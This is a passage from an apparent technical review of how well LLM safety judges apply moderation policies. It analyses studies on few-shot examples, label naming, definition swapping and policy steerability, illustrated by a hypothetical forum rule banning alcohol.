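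They also report that further prompting corrected only 34.8 per cent of the models' initial errors. This rescue rate pools prompts with definitions, examples, automatically chosen examples and definitions borrowed from a different dataset, so it does not show the effect of examples alone. Errors made with more than 90 per cent stated confidence were corrected least often, at 20.8 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for those made with 60 to 70 per cent confidence.

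Errors that the examples failed to fix only partly explain why accuracy rose so little. At 80.3 per cent accuracy, 19.7 verdicts in every 100 are wrong. If four examples corrected 34.8 per cent of these and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise by 6.9 points. It rose by only 1.2 points, so the examples would also have changed 5.7 of every 100 verdicts from right to wrong. An operator who counts only the errors that examples fix will overestimate how much the examples help.

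Examples helped far more on two tasks unrelated to harm, detecting irony and telling opinions from facts. Four examples raised average accuracy on these tasks from 65.1 to 78.8 per cent, while a definition raised it only to 68.5. The lower starting point left more room for improvement, but the models' concept of toxicity may also have been more fixed. The correlation between how well a model's prior concept fitted a dataset and its accuracy on that dataset was 0.41 without examples and 0.62 with them. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the correlation should have weakened if the examples had replaced the prior concept.

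This suggests that examples of ordinary harm will add little for the forum, because the judge already has a concept of it. Examples for the alcohol rule can help more, because the judge's prior concept gives the wrong answer there.

When a judge fails because it doesn't know a word, explaining the word may help more than giving an example. Alloula and colleagues added a few sentences to each NovelPrompts item explaining the new slang or event, and mean F1 rose by 0.06, three times the gain from correct examples. Command A gained 0.19, but Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations for other items did not significantly hurt performance. On MultilingualPrompts, explanations did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew the regional terms. If members of the forum start calling alcohol "alky", a one-line explanation in the prompt is probably a better first step than several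 labelled posts that use the word.

### How many examples

Two to four examples may be too few to show what examples can do. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) used up to 128 to detect illicit promotion, such as advertisements for drugs, gambling or stolen data, in tweets and search-engine results. The main dataset had 5,600 texts, half of them illicit. The models were open and had up to about 8 billion weights.

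On the yes-or-no question, most of the models improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off. The two Phi-3 models were erratic with few examples and improved sharply between 16 and 32. When the models had to choose among 13 categories, scores were still rising at 128 examples, presumably because each category needs its own examples.

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests on Mistral-7B to study the effect of labels. In one, they gave the model 32 examples with the labels removed. The false positive rate rose from 8 to 42 per cent, and the model did worse than with no examples. On the forum's 120 safe posts, false alarms would rise from about 10 to about 50. Without labels, the model seems to have defaulted to answering "illicit". A designer who adds typical posts for context without labelling them could cause the same problem.

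The other test changed the label names. With fewer than 16 examples, the model did best with the usual names, "benign" and "illicit", and poorly when these were swapped or replaced by neutral labels. With about 32 or more examples, it did as well with swapped or neutral labels as with the usual ones, or slightly better. With 13 categories, it never did as well with neutral labels as with the usual ones.

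The two papers seem to score swapped labels differently, which would explain why this result appears to contradict the finding that swapped labels barely matter. Wu and colleagues appear to have counted an answer as correct when it followed the swapped labels, so a poor score with few examples means that the model kept to the usual meaning of the words. Alloula and colleagues scored against the human labels, so in their tests an unchanged score means the same thing. The two studies therefore largely agree when the prompt has only a few examples, but Mistral-7B went on to learn the swapped labels from a longer prompt.

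The number of examples is the most likely reason for this difference. In the Bayesian calculation above, four swapped examples were too few to change a verdict, while 32 would have been more than enough. Model size is a weaker explanation. Many of the 13 judges are far larger than Mistral-7B, and earlier studies mostly found that larger models respond more to swapped labels, so we would expect the opposite result if size were the cause. The four judges that reacted on Sorry-Bench also differ widely in size, and include one with 3 billion weights and one with 111 billion.

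The task probably matters as well. Without examples, Mistral-7B caught only 51 per cent of the fraud advertisements, so it had a lot to learn about what counted as illicit. Models receive much more safety training on common kinds of harmful requests. Neither study gave large, current judges 32 or more swapped examples on a standard harm dataset, which would be necessary to separate these explanations.

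Until then, operators seem to need a few examples at most when the policy matches the ordinary idea of harm. When the policy departs from that idea, as with alcohol, 16 to 32 examples of that specific rule are a more sensible starting point.

### Which examples

An operator with a large stock of labelled posts can retrieve the ones most similar to each new post and use them as examples. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval beat random selection, whether the program compared the posts' wording or their meaning. The advantage was largest with eight or fewer examples. On the yes-or-no task, it shrank with about 32 or more examples, because a large random sample usually contains something relevant.

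Mishra and colleagues compared several ways of choosing examples on three sets of political texts. The table gives Mistral-7B's F1 scores with prompts that all contained the category definitions. The last row gives the F1 scores of the simple program that picks the most common label among the nearest texts.

| Choice of examples | Party manifestos | Protests in the US | Violence in Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
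| None | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Random | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.635 |
| The nearest two from each category | 0.513 | 0.668 | 0.719 |
| The nearest overall | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Commonest label among the nearest, no language model | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

Random examples were worse than none on two of the three datasets. The nearest examples worked best on all three, even though taking two from every category usually made the prompt longer. On manifestos and violence, where retrieval helped most, the simple program came close to the best prompt by using the labels of similar texts, without a definition. Most of the benefit therefore came from those labels.

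The language models improved on the program's accuracy when the nearest examples disagreed. On the reports of violence, when the examples all had the same label, the program was slightly more accurate, at 97.7 per cent against 96.9 for both Mistral-7B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. In the cases that most need judgement, where the two leading labels had almost equal support, the program scored 49.3 per cent, Mistral 58.4 and Llama 63.4, so even Llama was wrong on more than a third of them.

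One of the manifesto prompts shows how a near neighbour can mislead a model. Mistral had to label a sentence saying that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The human label was "market regulation", which only the fourth of the eight examples had. Mistral answered "economic growth", the label on the nearest example.

On the forum, copying the label of similar posts would work for most questions about brewing. But a question about the yeast in alcohol-free ginger beer would retrieve mostly the same UNSAFE posts, and copying their label would produce a false alarm. The stock of examples needs safe posts close to the boundary as well as unsafe ones.

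Retrieval also makes mistakes in the stored examples do more damage. Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels on the retrieved examples and looked at items that the model had previously given one of those labels. On the reports of violence, Llama switched 89 per cent of these items to the other label, and 79 per cent even with the correct definitions in the prompt. On manifestos, the definitions reduced the figure from 71 to 9 per cent. Similarly, if a forum operator rewrites a rule but leaves the old labels on the stored posts, the judge may keep applying the old rule.

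Tests of retrieval can also overstate how well a judge performs. Wu and colleagues hid an exact copy of the test item, with its correct label, among as many as 127 unrelated examples, and three of the four models tested found it almost every time. A stock that contains copies of the test posts will therefore produce very high scores that show only that the judge can look up an answer. Mishra and colleagues removed identical texts, but when they also excluded examples from the same manifesto as the test sentence, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483, a loss of nearly half the gain from retrieval. When a forum tests a judge on posts from a thread, it should keep that whole thread out of the stock, and probably all other posts by the same members.

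Retrieval can also save less labelling than it seems to. Wu and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with 200 examples in its prompt to the same model fine-tuned on 4,480 texts. The prompted version had an F1 score of 0.943, and the best fine-tuned version 0.952. They describe this as a similar result from 22 times fewer labelled examples. But the program chose a new set of 200 examples for each text, apparently from the same 4,480, so someone still had to label them all. An operator with that many labels could also train a small classifier. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) found that fine-tuned models did better on toxicity than models with zero-shot or few-shot prompts, though only slightly better than the best prompted models.

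Software can also pick one fixed set of examples by trying different combinations. Casanova and colleagues used a tool called DSPy to search 100 labelled texts for the examples that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy with the chosen examples averaged 80.2 per cent, lower than with four random examples and almost exactly the same as with none. GPT-4o-mini improved from 81.6 to 84.4 per cent, but the smallest Llama model fell from 76.7 to 72.3. With so few texts to check against, the tool may have picked combinations that did well on them by luck.

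If the examples are the same for every post, they need to cover the whole policy. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when one kind of illicit promotion is missing from 64 examples, half of them benign. The table shows the share of illicit texts that Mistral-7B caught in five of the 12 categories.

| Category of the test texts | No examples | Examples from other categories only | Examples from this category too |
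| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 91.0 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Fraud | 51.2 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Gambling | 59.9 | 67.1 | 80.4 |
| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 76.4 | 98.8 |
| Illicit marketing services | 72.6 | 62.7 | 91.8 |

For seven of the 12 categories, leaving out the category's own examples lowered the score by less than six points. The model could recognise fraud after seeing examples of drugs, weapons and gambling. Some of the improvement from adding examples may have come from the model answering "illicit" more often, because accuracy on benign texts fell from 87.9 per cent without examples to 84.3 per cent with them.

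Surrogacy is the closest match to the alcohol rule. It is legal in some places and banned in others, and an ordinary advertisement for it looks little like one for weapons. Examples of other illicit goods hardly helped the judge catch surrogacy advertisements, but a few examples of surrogacy raised the share it caught to almost 99 per cent. The forum's operator should therefore use most of the space for the alcohol rule and any other rule that a general idea of harm doesn't cover.

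### Keeping harm apart from what goes with it

Harmful posts often differ from harmless ones in ways besides the harm itself. They may be ruder, shorter, or more often about certain groups of people. If every UNSAFE example contains a swear word and no SAFE example does, the examples fit a rule about swearing as well as they fit a rule about harm, and the judge could follow either.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts of exactly this kind. Each had 16 examples with the labels 0 and 1, in which two features always coincided. In one set-up all the toxic comments might mention women and all the harmless ones men. The test items then separated the features, with toxic comments about men and harmless comments about women. For each feature, the researchers calculated

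accuracy on a feature = test items labelled according to that feature ÷ all test items

The two features disagree on every test item, so the two accuracies add up to 1. A score of 0.9 for toxicity means the model followed toxicity on 90% of the items and the other feature on 10%. A score of 0.5 means it followed each feature equally often.

The researchers tested two GPT-3 models on 1,200 items for each pair of features. When labeling reviews, both models strongly favored sentiment over length, punctuation or subject. When labeling comments for toxicity, they were about as likely to go by a comment's length, its capital letters, or the gender, religion, race or sexuality it mentioned as by whether it was toxic. This does not prove that they had learned those other rules, since random guessing would also score 0.5.

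Both models are several generations old, and the labels 0 and 1 gave no hint of the task. A current judge with a written rule and labels such as SAFE and UNSAFE would probably favour harm much more strongly as the basis for its labels. Si and colleagues tested some of these additions one at a time. The table shows the average effect of each, in percentage points, on text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model. The middle column leaves out the reviews, where the model already preferred the usual feature.

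| Change to the prompt | Towards the usual feature, such as toxicity | Towards the other feature, such as length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 59.1 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label names | +7.1 | +24.4 |
| An instruction that names the feature | +12.2 | +24.2 |
| A short reason after each example | +6.9 | +33.8 |
| Half of the examples separate the features | +9.4 | +21.1 |

Every change helped, but none was enough alone. Even with an instruction, the model used the wrong feature on nearly 30 per cent of the items when the usual feature was the intended one. Examples that separated the features were no more effective than an instruction, so they should supplement the written rule. On the toxicity data, the changes moved the model towards the other features more easily than towards toxicity.

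Which features correlate with harm depends on the dataset. Atil and colleagues had people label about 11,500 texts for toxicity and for the social group mentioned. Of the texts that mentioned Black people, 75 per cent were toxic, compared with 33 per cent of those that mentioned Native Americans. Examples drawn at random from such a collection would make the mention of some groups look like evidence of harm. Atil and colleagues also point out that a swear word can appear in a compliment.

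Policies differ on swearing. One definition that Casanova and colleagues used counts any profanity as offensive, while under another, profanity that doesn't target a group is not hate speech. An operator has to decide which features, such as swearing, are part of the rule before trying to separate the others from it.

In a small set of examples, a feature such as length is especially likely to line up with the labels by chance. Suppose that half of all posts are long, whatever their label, and the operator picks two UNSAFE and two SAFE posts at random. The chance that both posts with one label are long and both with the other are short is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. With four independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one lines up with the labels is 1 − (7/8)⁴, about 41 per cent. With eight examples instead of four, that chance falls to about 3 per cent.

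A larger sample helps less when a feature actually correlates with harm. If 80 per cent of unsafe posts and 20 per cent of safe ones are rude, rudeness will match the labels perfectly in 41 per cent of random sets of four. A perfect match is rare in a set of 16, but rudeness will still predict the label about 80 per cent of the time, so the operator has to balance the examples deliberately.

One way is to write the posts in pairs that have the same subject, tone and length but different labels. In this invented set for the forum, two pairs are polite and two are rude, and two are short and two are long.

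| Tone and length | UNSAFE | SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polite, short | How do I break my neighbour's lock? | How do I oil my neighbour's lock? |
| Rude, short | What can I feed that damn dog to kill it? | What can I feed that damn dog to calm it? |
| Polite, long | I sold some furniture online this year and would like advice, please, on hiding the income from the tax office. | I sold some furniture online this year and would like advice, please, on declaring the income to the tax office. |
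| Rude, long | My idiot boss never pays on time and I'm sick of this crap, so how do I slash his tyres without being caught? | My idiot boss never pays on time and I'm sick of this crap, so how do I make a formal complaint about him? |

The operator can check any set of examples by calculating, for each feature,

gap = share of posts with the feature that are UNSAFE − share of posts without it that are UNSAFE

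Here two of the four rude posts and two of the four polite ones are UNSAFE, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for length and for each of the four subjects. A judge that relied only on one of these features could not do better than chance on the examples.

The four examples in the forum's original prompt are already balanced on subject and length. Each label has one post about locks and one about lamb, and one post of seven words and one of ten. But all four posts are polite, so they don't show that a rude post can be safe. A gap can't be calculated for a feature that never varies, and the problem is easy to overlook because nothing in the examples looks wrong.

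Alcohol needs different treatment because the forum's policy makes any post about it UNSAFE. Balancing it would teach the judge to ignore that rule. The operator should label every post that mentions alcohol as UNSAFE and pair it with a similar post that doesn't. For example, the question about which red wine goes with roast lamb could be paired with one about which mint sauce does. The pairs should cover beer, spirits and brewing as well as wine, in rude and polite versions, so that alcohol is the only thing the UNSAFE posts share. It may also help to add a short reason after each example, such as "This post mentions alcohol." In the tests by Si and colleagues, adding such reasons was the most effective way to move the instruction-tuned model towards a feature it would not have chosen by itself.

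## Writing the definition and naming the labels

The forum's operator can state the alcohol rule in one line, which takes far less work than labelling 32 posts about beer and wine. But the rule is useful only if the judge applies it. Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of this, since the judges tested by Alloula and colleagues scored about the same with and without the standard safety definition. A better test is to change the definition so that some of the correct verdicts change, then count how many of those verdicts the judge changes too. A judge that makes most of the required changes has high steerability.

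### Policies that contradict the usual idea of harm

Alloula and colleagues' standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It classifies a request as unsafe only at high severity, so most neutral questions on these subjects are safe. The researchers also wrote two altered versions. One classifies every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classifies any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm. Annotators had recorded each request's subject and severity separately, so the researchers could derive the correct verdict under each version.

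On MultilingualPrompts, the new policies required the judges to change more than 15 per cent of their verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 per cent on average. That is about 39 of the 779 verdicts, when at least 117 should have changed. Even if all 39 changes were correct, the judges missed two thirds of the required changes. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

An absurd policy, which made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe, gave the opposite result. The test set had 240 texts: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges scored above 95 per cent, so they could clearly read and apply an unfamiliar rule. They also did well when the rule covered only other sports, or all sports. With the standard safety policy, the judges scored 58 per cent, the same as a judge that called every text safe.

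The ball-sports policy led to more mistakes on requests that really were harmful. None of the requests in MultilingualPrompts mentions sport, so all of them are safe under this policy, and most judges passed them all. The Claude models wrongly flagged 15 to 35 per cent, and Tiny Aya and NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail model also wrongly flagged more than 15 per cent. About 40 per cent of the requests are unsafe under the standard policy, so if the mistakes all fell on those, the Claude models still flagged about 40 to 90 per cent of them.

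These results conflict on whether a judge would follow the forum's rule. The sports test suggests that a judge will readily ban a harmless subject. But the judges mostly failed to apply the altered policies, and the stricter of those also added bans, on neutral mentions of sensitive subjects. Alcohol probably falls between sports and those sensitive subjects. It is an everyday subject, but models have probably learned in training to distinguish a question about wine from one about selling it to children, and the forum's rule ignores that distinction.

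Judges also differ in how readily they adapt to an altered policy. Those that adapted to one altered policy tended to adapt to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy under the standard policy. With only 13 judges, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Still, an operator has little reason to expect the judge with the best benchmark score to also be the best at applying the alcohol rule.

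### Labels called A and B

Alloula and colleagues then gave the judges the same policies in their A and B prompt, which does not mention safety and explains, subject by subject, which requests belong in which category. Under the standard policy, average F1 stayed the same on MultilingualPrompts and rose by only 0.01 on NovelPrompts. Under the altered policies, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. Accuracy also rose, so the extra changes were mostly correct.

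The judges had therefore understood more of the altered policies than their SAFE and UNSAFE verdicts showed. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the judges' internal safety boundary, meaning their prior concept of harm, rather than a misunderstanding of the policy or the requests.

The label names are one likely cause. Asking where to find help with self-harm is not unsafe in the ordinary sense of the word, but the stricter policy requires a judge to label it "unsafe". The label "A" has no ordinary meaning that could conflict with the policy. This would fit the earlier finding that models learn neutral labels from examples more easily than swapped ones.

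However, the two prompts differ in more than their label names. The safety version first graded content as low or high severity, then called a request unsafe if any subject reached high severity. Under the first altered policy, a judge that passed a request about self-harm had to grade it as low severity and then translate that grade to SAFE. The A and B version linked subjects directly to categories and spelled out both outcomes for nearly every subject, which may have made it easier to follow.

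The equal scores under the standard policy don't rule this out. A judge can get most of those verdicts right from its prior concept without relying closely on the rules, so clearer rules would help mainly when the policy is unusual. Two more prompts would separate the explanations. One would keep the labels SAFE and UNSAFE but use the subject-by-subject rules, and the other would use A and B with the severity grades. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence that the whole rewrite works but weaker evidence that the letters are the reason.

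An operator can make both changes without knowing which one helps. The forum's rule might then read:

```
Put the last post into category A or category B.

Under the injury and crime definition, a post is Category A if it helps someone hurt people or break the law, and Category B otherwise.

Alcohol
- Category A if the post mentions alcohol in any way, even neutrally.
- Category B if it does not mention alcohol.

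If the post is in category A under either heading, answer A.
Otherwise, answer B.
```

The forum's software can turn A back into UNSAFE afterwards. If the prompt also contains examples, they need the new labels too.

### Definitions borrowed from other datasets

A less drastic way to change a policy is to replace it with an existing one. Casanova and colleagues had models label toxicity datasets using definitions written for other datasets or related concepts. Some were narrow, such as a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on someone's race, religion or gender. Others were broad, such as a definition of toxicity in games that covers any disruptive behaviour.

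The table compares six such definitions with the datasets' own. A verdict counts as changed if it differs from the verdict given when the prompt only names the task. The shift in texts flagged is the difference, in percentage points, from the share flagged under the dataset's own definition.

| Definition in the prompt | Shift in texts flagged | Verdicts changed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) |
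| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dataset's own | Reference | 11.3 | 82.0 | 88.1 |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | −12.1 | 23.1 | 78.5 | 88.1 |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | −7.2 | 17.5 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| Toxicity (GameTox) | +0.5 | 15.4 | 79.6 | 86.5 |
| Offensive language (OLID) | +5.1 | 10.9 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Toxicity in general | +8.8 | 9.2 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| Toxicity in games | +13.1 | 13.3 | 76.4 | 88.5 |

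The models flagged fewer texts under narrow definitions and more under most of the broader ones, so they were clearly using the definitions. Much of this effect does not show up in accuracy. The Twitter definition changed 23.1 per cent of verdicts, but accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than with no definition. Because there are only two labels, every changed verdict went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so about 11 verdicts in every 100 must have become right and about 12 wrong.

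The choice of definition also had large effects on single datasets that are not visible in the averages. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6 per cent with the gaming definition to 78.4 per cent with the Twitter one, a difference of about 17 points. Changing the model made a difference of about 5 points on average.

One borrowed definition did slightly better than the datasets' own. Casanova and colleagues suggest that annotators' labels may sometimes fit another wording better than the official one. The same could happen on the forum if moderators have always allowed cooking wine. A judge that applies the written rule would then disagree with their labels, and the operator would have to decide whether to change the rule or the labels.

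The models' stated confidence did not indicate when the definition was wrong. It averaged 87.0 per cent with no definition and stayed between 85.0 and 90.6 per cent in all the other conditions. Casanova and colleagues point out that this confidence probably reflects how sure a model is of its verdict under the instructions it received, not whether those instructions are right. A check for low-confidence verdicts is therefore unlikely to reveal that an operator has pasted in last year's policy by mistake.

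Repeating the instructions also has limited value. In a separate test, when a model made an error, the researchers gave it some examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 7.5 per cent of the errors after the first step and 18.7 per cent after the third. Among errors made with high confidence, it corrected only 8.5 per cent.

### Choosing a model whose concept fits

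If instructions can only partly change a model's concept of harm, it makes sense to choose a model whose concept is already close to the policy. Casanova and colleagues' measure of definition fit is meant for this, and it needs no labelled texts. It compares the model's own account of the concept with the dataset's definition. A sentence encoder turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the fit is the similarity between the two lists. They average the result over six encoders because any one of them might give unusual similarity scores.

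The partial correlation of 0.41 between fit and accuracy, mentioned earlier, compares models on the same dataset, because some datasets are easier for every model. Without that adjustment, the correlation was 0.74. The adjustment also reduced a misleading correlation between accuracy and a model's ability to reproduce a dataset's texts from memory, from −0.80 to −0.19.

A correlation of 0.41 means that fit accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models on the same task. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.15 to 0.62. The correlation remained positive when the prompt included the dataset's definition, so supplying a definition did not make the model's own concept irrelevant. Casanova and colleagues note that they did not test the effect of changing a model's concept, so models with a better fit might do well for some other reason.

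The measure may not help much with the alcohol rule. The forum's policy matches the ordinary idea of harm except in one clause, and comparing whole passages could easily miss a single clause. Also, every candidate model would probably leave alcohol out of its explanation. The measure seems more useful for choosing between models when the whole concept is in dispute, as with hate speech and general rudeness.

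### Moving definitions between labels

Mishra and colleagues used a more severe test, which they call a counterfactual audit. They kept all the label names and all the definitions of a political codebook, but attached every definition to a different label. The definition of a rally might appear under "march", for example. If a text's original label is j, the moved definition now supports another label, π(j), and each answer falls into one of four groups:

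- definition, if the answer is π(j)
- original, if the answer is j
- other, if it is any other permitted label
- invalid, if it is not a permitted label

The prompts contained no labelled demonstrations. The table shows Mistral-7B's results as percentages, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
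| Protests in the US | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

On the protest reports, Mistral chose the original label five times as often as the label that fit the new definition. Choosing at random among the codebook's eight categories would have matched the new definition 12.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Mistral did. On the other two datasets, most answers matched neither label, which suggests that the moved definitions disrupted Mistral's labelling more than they guided it.

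Llama-3.3-70B did better in a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement. It followed the new definition on 24.5 per cent of the texts about protests and the same share of those about violence, but chose the original label about twice as often. It never followed the new definition on manifestos.

Fine-tuning strengthened the original mapping. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human labels from each dataset, then repeated the audit. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 points. Agreement with the moved definitions fell for both models on protests and clearly rose only for Llama on manifestos, by 2 points. Ordinary F1 scores improved in all six cases, so a standard accuracy check would have shown only improvement. If the forum trains a judge on its old labels and later rewrites the policy, the judge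 may well keep applying the old policy.

Relabelled examples were far more effective than the definitions alone. When every definition was moved but the retrieved examples kept their original labels, Mistral's F1 against the new mapping was at most 0.025. When the examples were also relabelled, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

The audit makes the task look harder than it is for most operators, who would never ask a judge to call a march a rally. It leaves the categories unchanged but gives them names that contradict their meaning. The alcohol rule instead moves the boundary between SAFE and UNSAFE without renaming either. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not test whether a model can learn a new boundary.

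Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran a similar test on HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Three definitions can be matched to three labels in six ways, only one of which is correct. The researchers scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and about 0 for guessing. They describe an answer that follows a definition moved to another label as a mistake, so they appear to have scored against the original labels.

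That makes it possible to calculate what a fully obedient model would score. If the three labels are equally common, such a model's scores over all six arrangements average zero, because each group of posts receives each label equally often. The average for the five wrong arrangements must then be:

expected score = −(score with the correct arrangement) ÷ 5

A model that ignored the definitions would have the same score throughout.

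| Model | Correct arrangement | Average of the wrong arrangements | Expected if fully obedient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

GPT-4 saw 500 posts with each label, so the calculation fits it best. Its score fell by 0.15, about 30 per cent of the way from ignoring the definitions to following them. These figures seem to show GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 relying more on something other than the definitions in the prompt, although Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally give the definitions priority. Phi-3's score moved more than halfway. Phi-3 might have followed many of the moved definitions, or they might have confused it into guessing. A single score cannot separate these possibilities, as the four groups in the audit do. Mistral-7B's score was so close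 to guessing even with correct definitions that its result means little.

Correct definitions did help on HateXplain. Compared with a prompt that had none, they raised GPT-4's score from 0.33 to 0.36, LLaMA-3's from 0.14 to 0.23 and Mistral-7B's from 0.01 to 0.12. The smaller models gained more, perhaps because their concept of hate speech was less developed. But GPT-4's score with correct definitions was 0.36, 0.42 or 0.44 in different experiments in the same paper, so its gain of 0.03 may be noise.

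### Why definitions seem to work in some studies

The best evidence that judges do follow definitions comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of one policy on the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Both versions covered the same risks, but the strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used phrases such as "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Each judge used both versions to assess 200 records of agents at work.

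Switching from strict to lenient changed 70.5 per cent of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 61.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 59 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, 35 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash and 32 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from UNSAFE to SAFE, as expected. Noise cannot explain this, because the noise floor was below 7 per cent for every judge and noise would have produced changes in both directions. Almost all changes were also in the expected direction with a third benchmark and a second policy.

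Part of the difference between these rates and the 5 per cent that Alloula and colleagues found comes from the choice of items. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many disputed cases, which human annotators labelled differently under strict and lenient standards. Such cases make up about 10 per cent of the benchmark but half of the main sample. If the 200 records had the same balance, human verdicts would have changed on about 100 of them. By that standard, Claude Haiku and Gemini changed too few verdicts and the other three judges changed too many. In the tests by Alloula and colleagues, only a little over 15 per cent of verdicts had to change, so even a perfect judge would have had a much lower flip rate.

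The studies also asked for different kinds of change.

| Study | Change to the definition | What it contradicts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weng and colleagues | Strict to lenient on every risk | Little, since both standards are familiar | 32 to 70.5% of verdicts changed, nearly all as expected |
| Casanova and colleagues | A related definition from elsewhere | Part of the prior concept | 9 to 23% changed, mostly in the direction of the new definition |
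| Alloula and colleagues | Only ball sports are unsafe | Little, when the texts are harmless | Most judges above 95% accuracy |
| Alloula and colleagues | New boundaries for sensitive subjects | The prior concept of harm | About 5% changed, more than 15% should have |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Definitions exchanged among three labels | The meaning of the label names | Scores fell by 0 to 0.15 |
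| Mishra and colleagues | Every definition moved to another label | The meaning of the label names | 3 to 13% of Mistral's answers followed the new definition |

A model presumably already has a rough scale of how harmful texts are. Asking it to be stricter or more lenient moves the cut-off on that scale, which models seem to do easily. They can also follow a simple rule about a subject that has little to do with harm, such as football. They start to have difficulty when the policy ranks texts in a different order than they would, for example by treating a neutral question about sex as worse than encouragement to self-harm. They have the most difficulty when the policy contradicts the plain meaning of the labels.

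The stricter policy tested by Alloula and colleagues is a problem for this explanation, because it too only moves a cut-off. But it moves the cut-off so far that a request for help counts as unsafe, and developers probably train models to treat such requests as harmless. The explanation also rests on comparisons between studies that used different models and texts. To test it properly, researchers would have to give the same judges the same texts under a series of policies, each a little further from the ordinary idea of harm.

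For the forum, the most informative figure is the share of required label changes that a judge makes. A study's flip rate or accuracy score does not show this by itself. If ten test posts should change from SAFE to UNSAFE when the alcohol rule is added and seven do, the judge's steerability for that rule is 70 per cent, whatever its overall accuracy.

### Judges trained to apply a supplied policy

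Most of the judges above are general models, but developers have begun to train specialised ones to apply a policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two such judges with the general models they were made from. In the main test, each prompt contained several policies, and a judge got credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every policy. The larger judge got credit for 46.3 per cent of texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the model it was made from and 43.2 per cent for gpt-5-thinking, another general model.

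The gains were smaller on two public moderation datasets, where F1 rose from 80.4 to 82.9 per cent on one and from 76.7 to 79.3 per cent on the other. Smaller gains would be expected if those datasets mostly match the ordinary idea of harm, which the general model has already learned. OpenAI does not report how far the policies in its main test depart from that idea, so the result is only indirect evidence that the judge would apply an unusual rule.

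The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was among the 13 judges that Alloula and colleagues tested. They name the other two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Nemotron, as weak on the ball-sports policy, but not gpt-oss-safeguard. Training on a fixed list of harms may make a judge less steerable, and training on supplied policies may avoid at least some of that damage. Operators can also read the reasoning that the gpt-oss-safeguard models write out. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy, so reasoning that refers to the alcohol rule does not prove that the judge applied the rule correctly.

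*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 conversations to test how well judges read policies. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules. The third had 33 rules and a similar structure, but used invented concepts so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety. The judge had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven. The table gives the percentage of fully correct lists.

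| Judge and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

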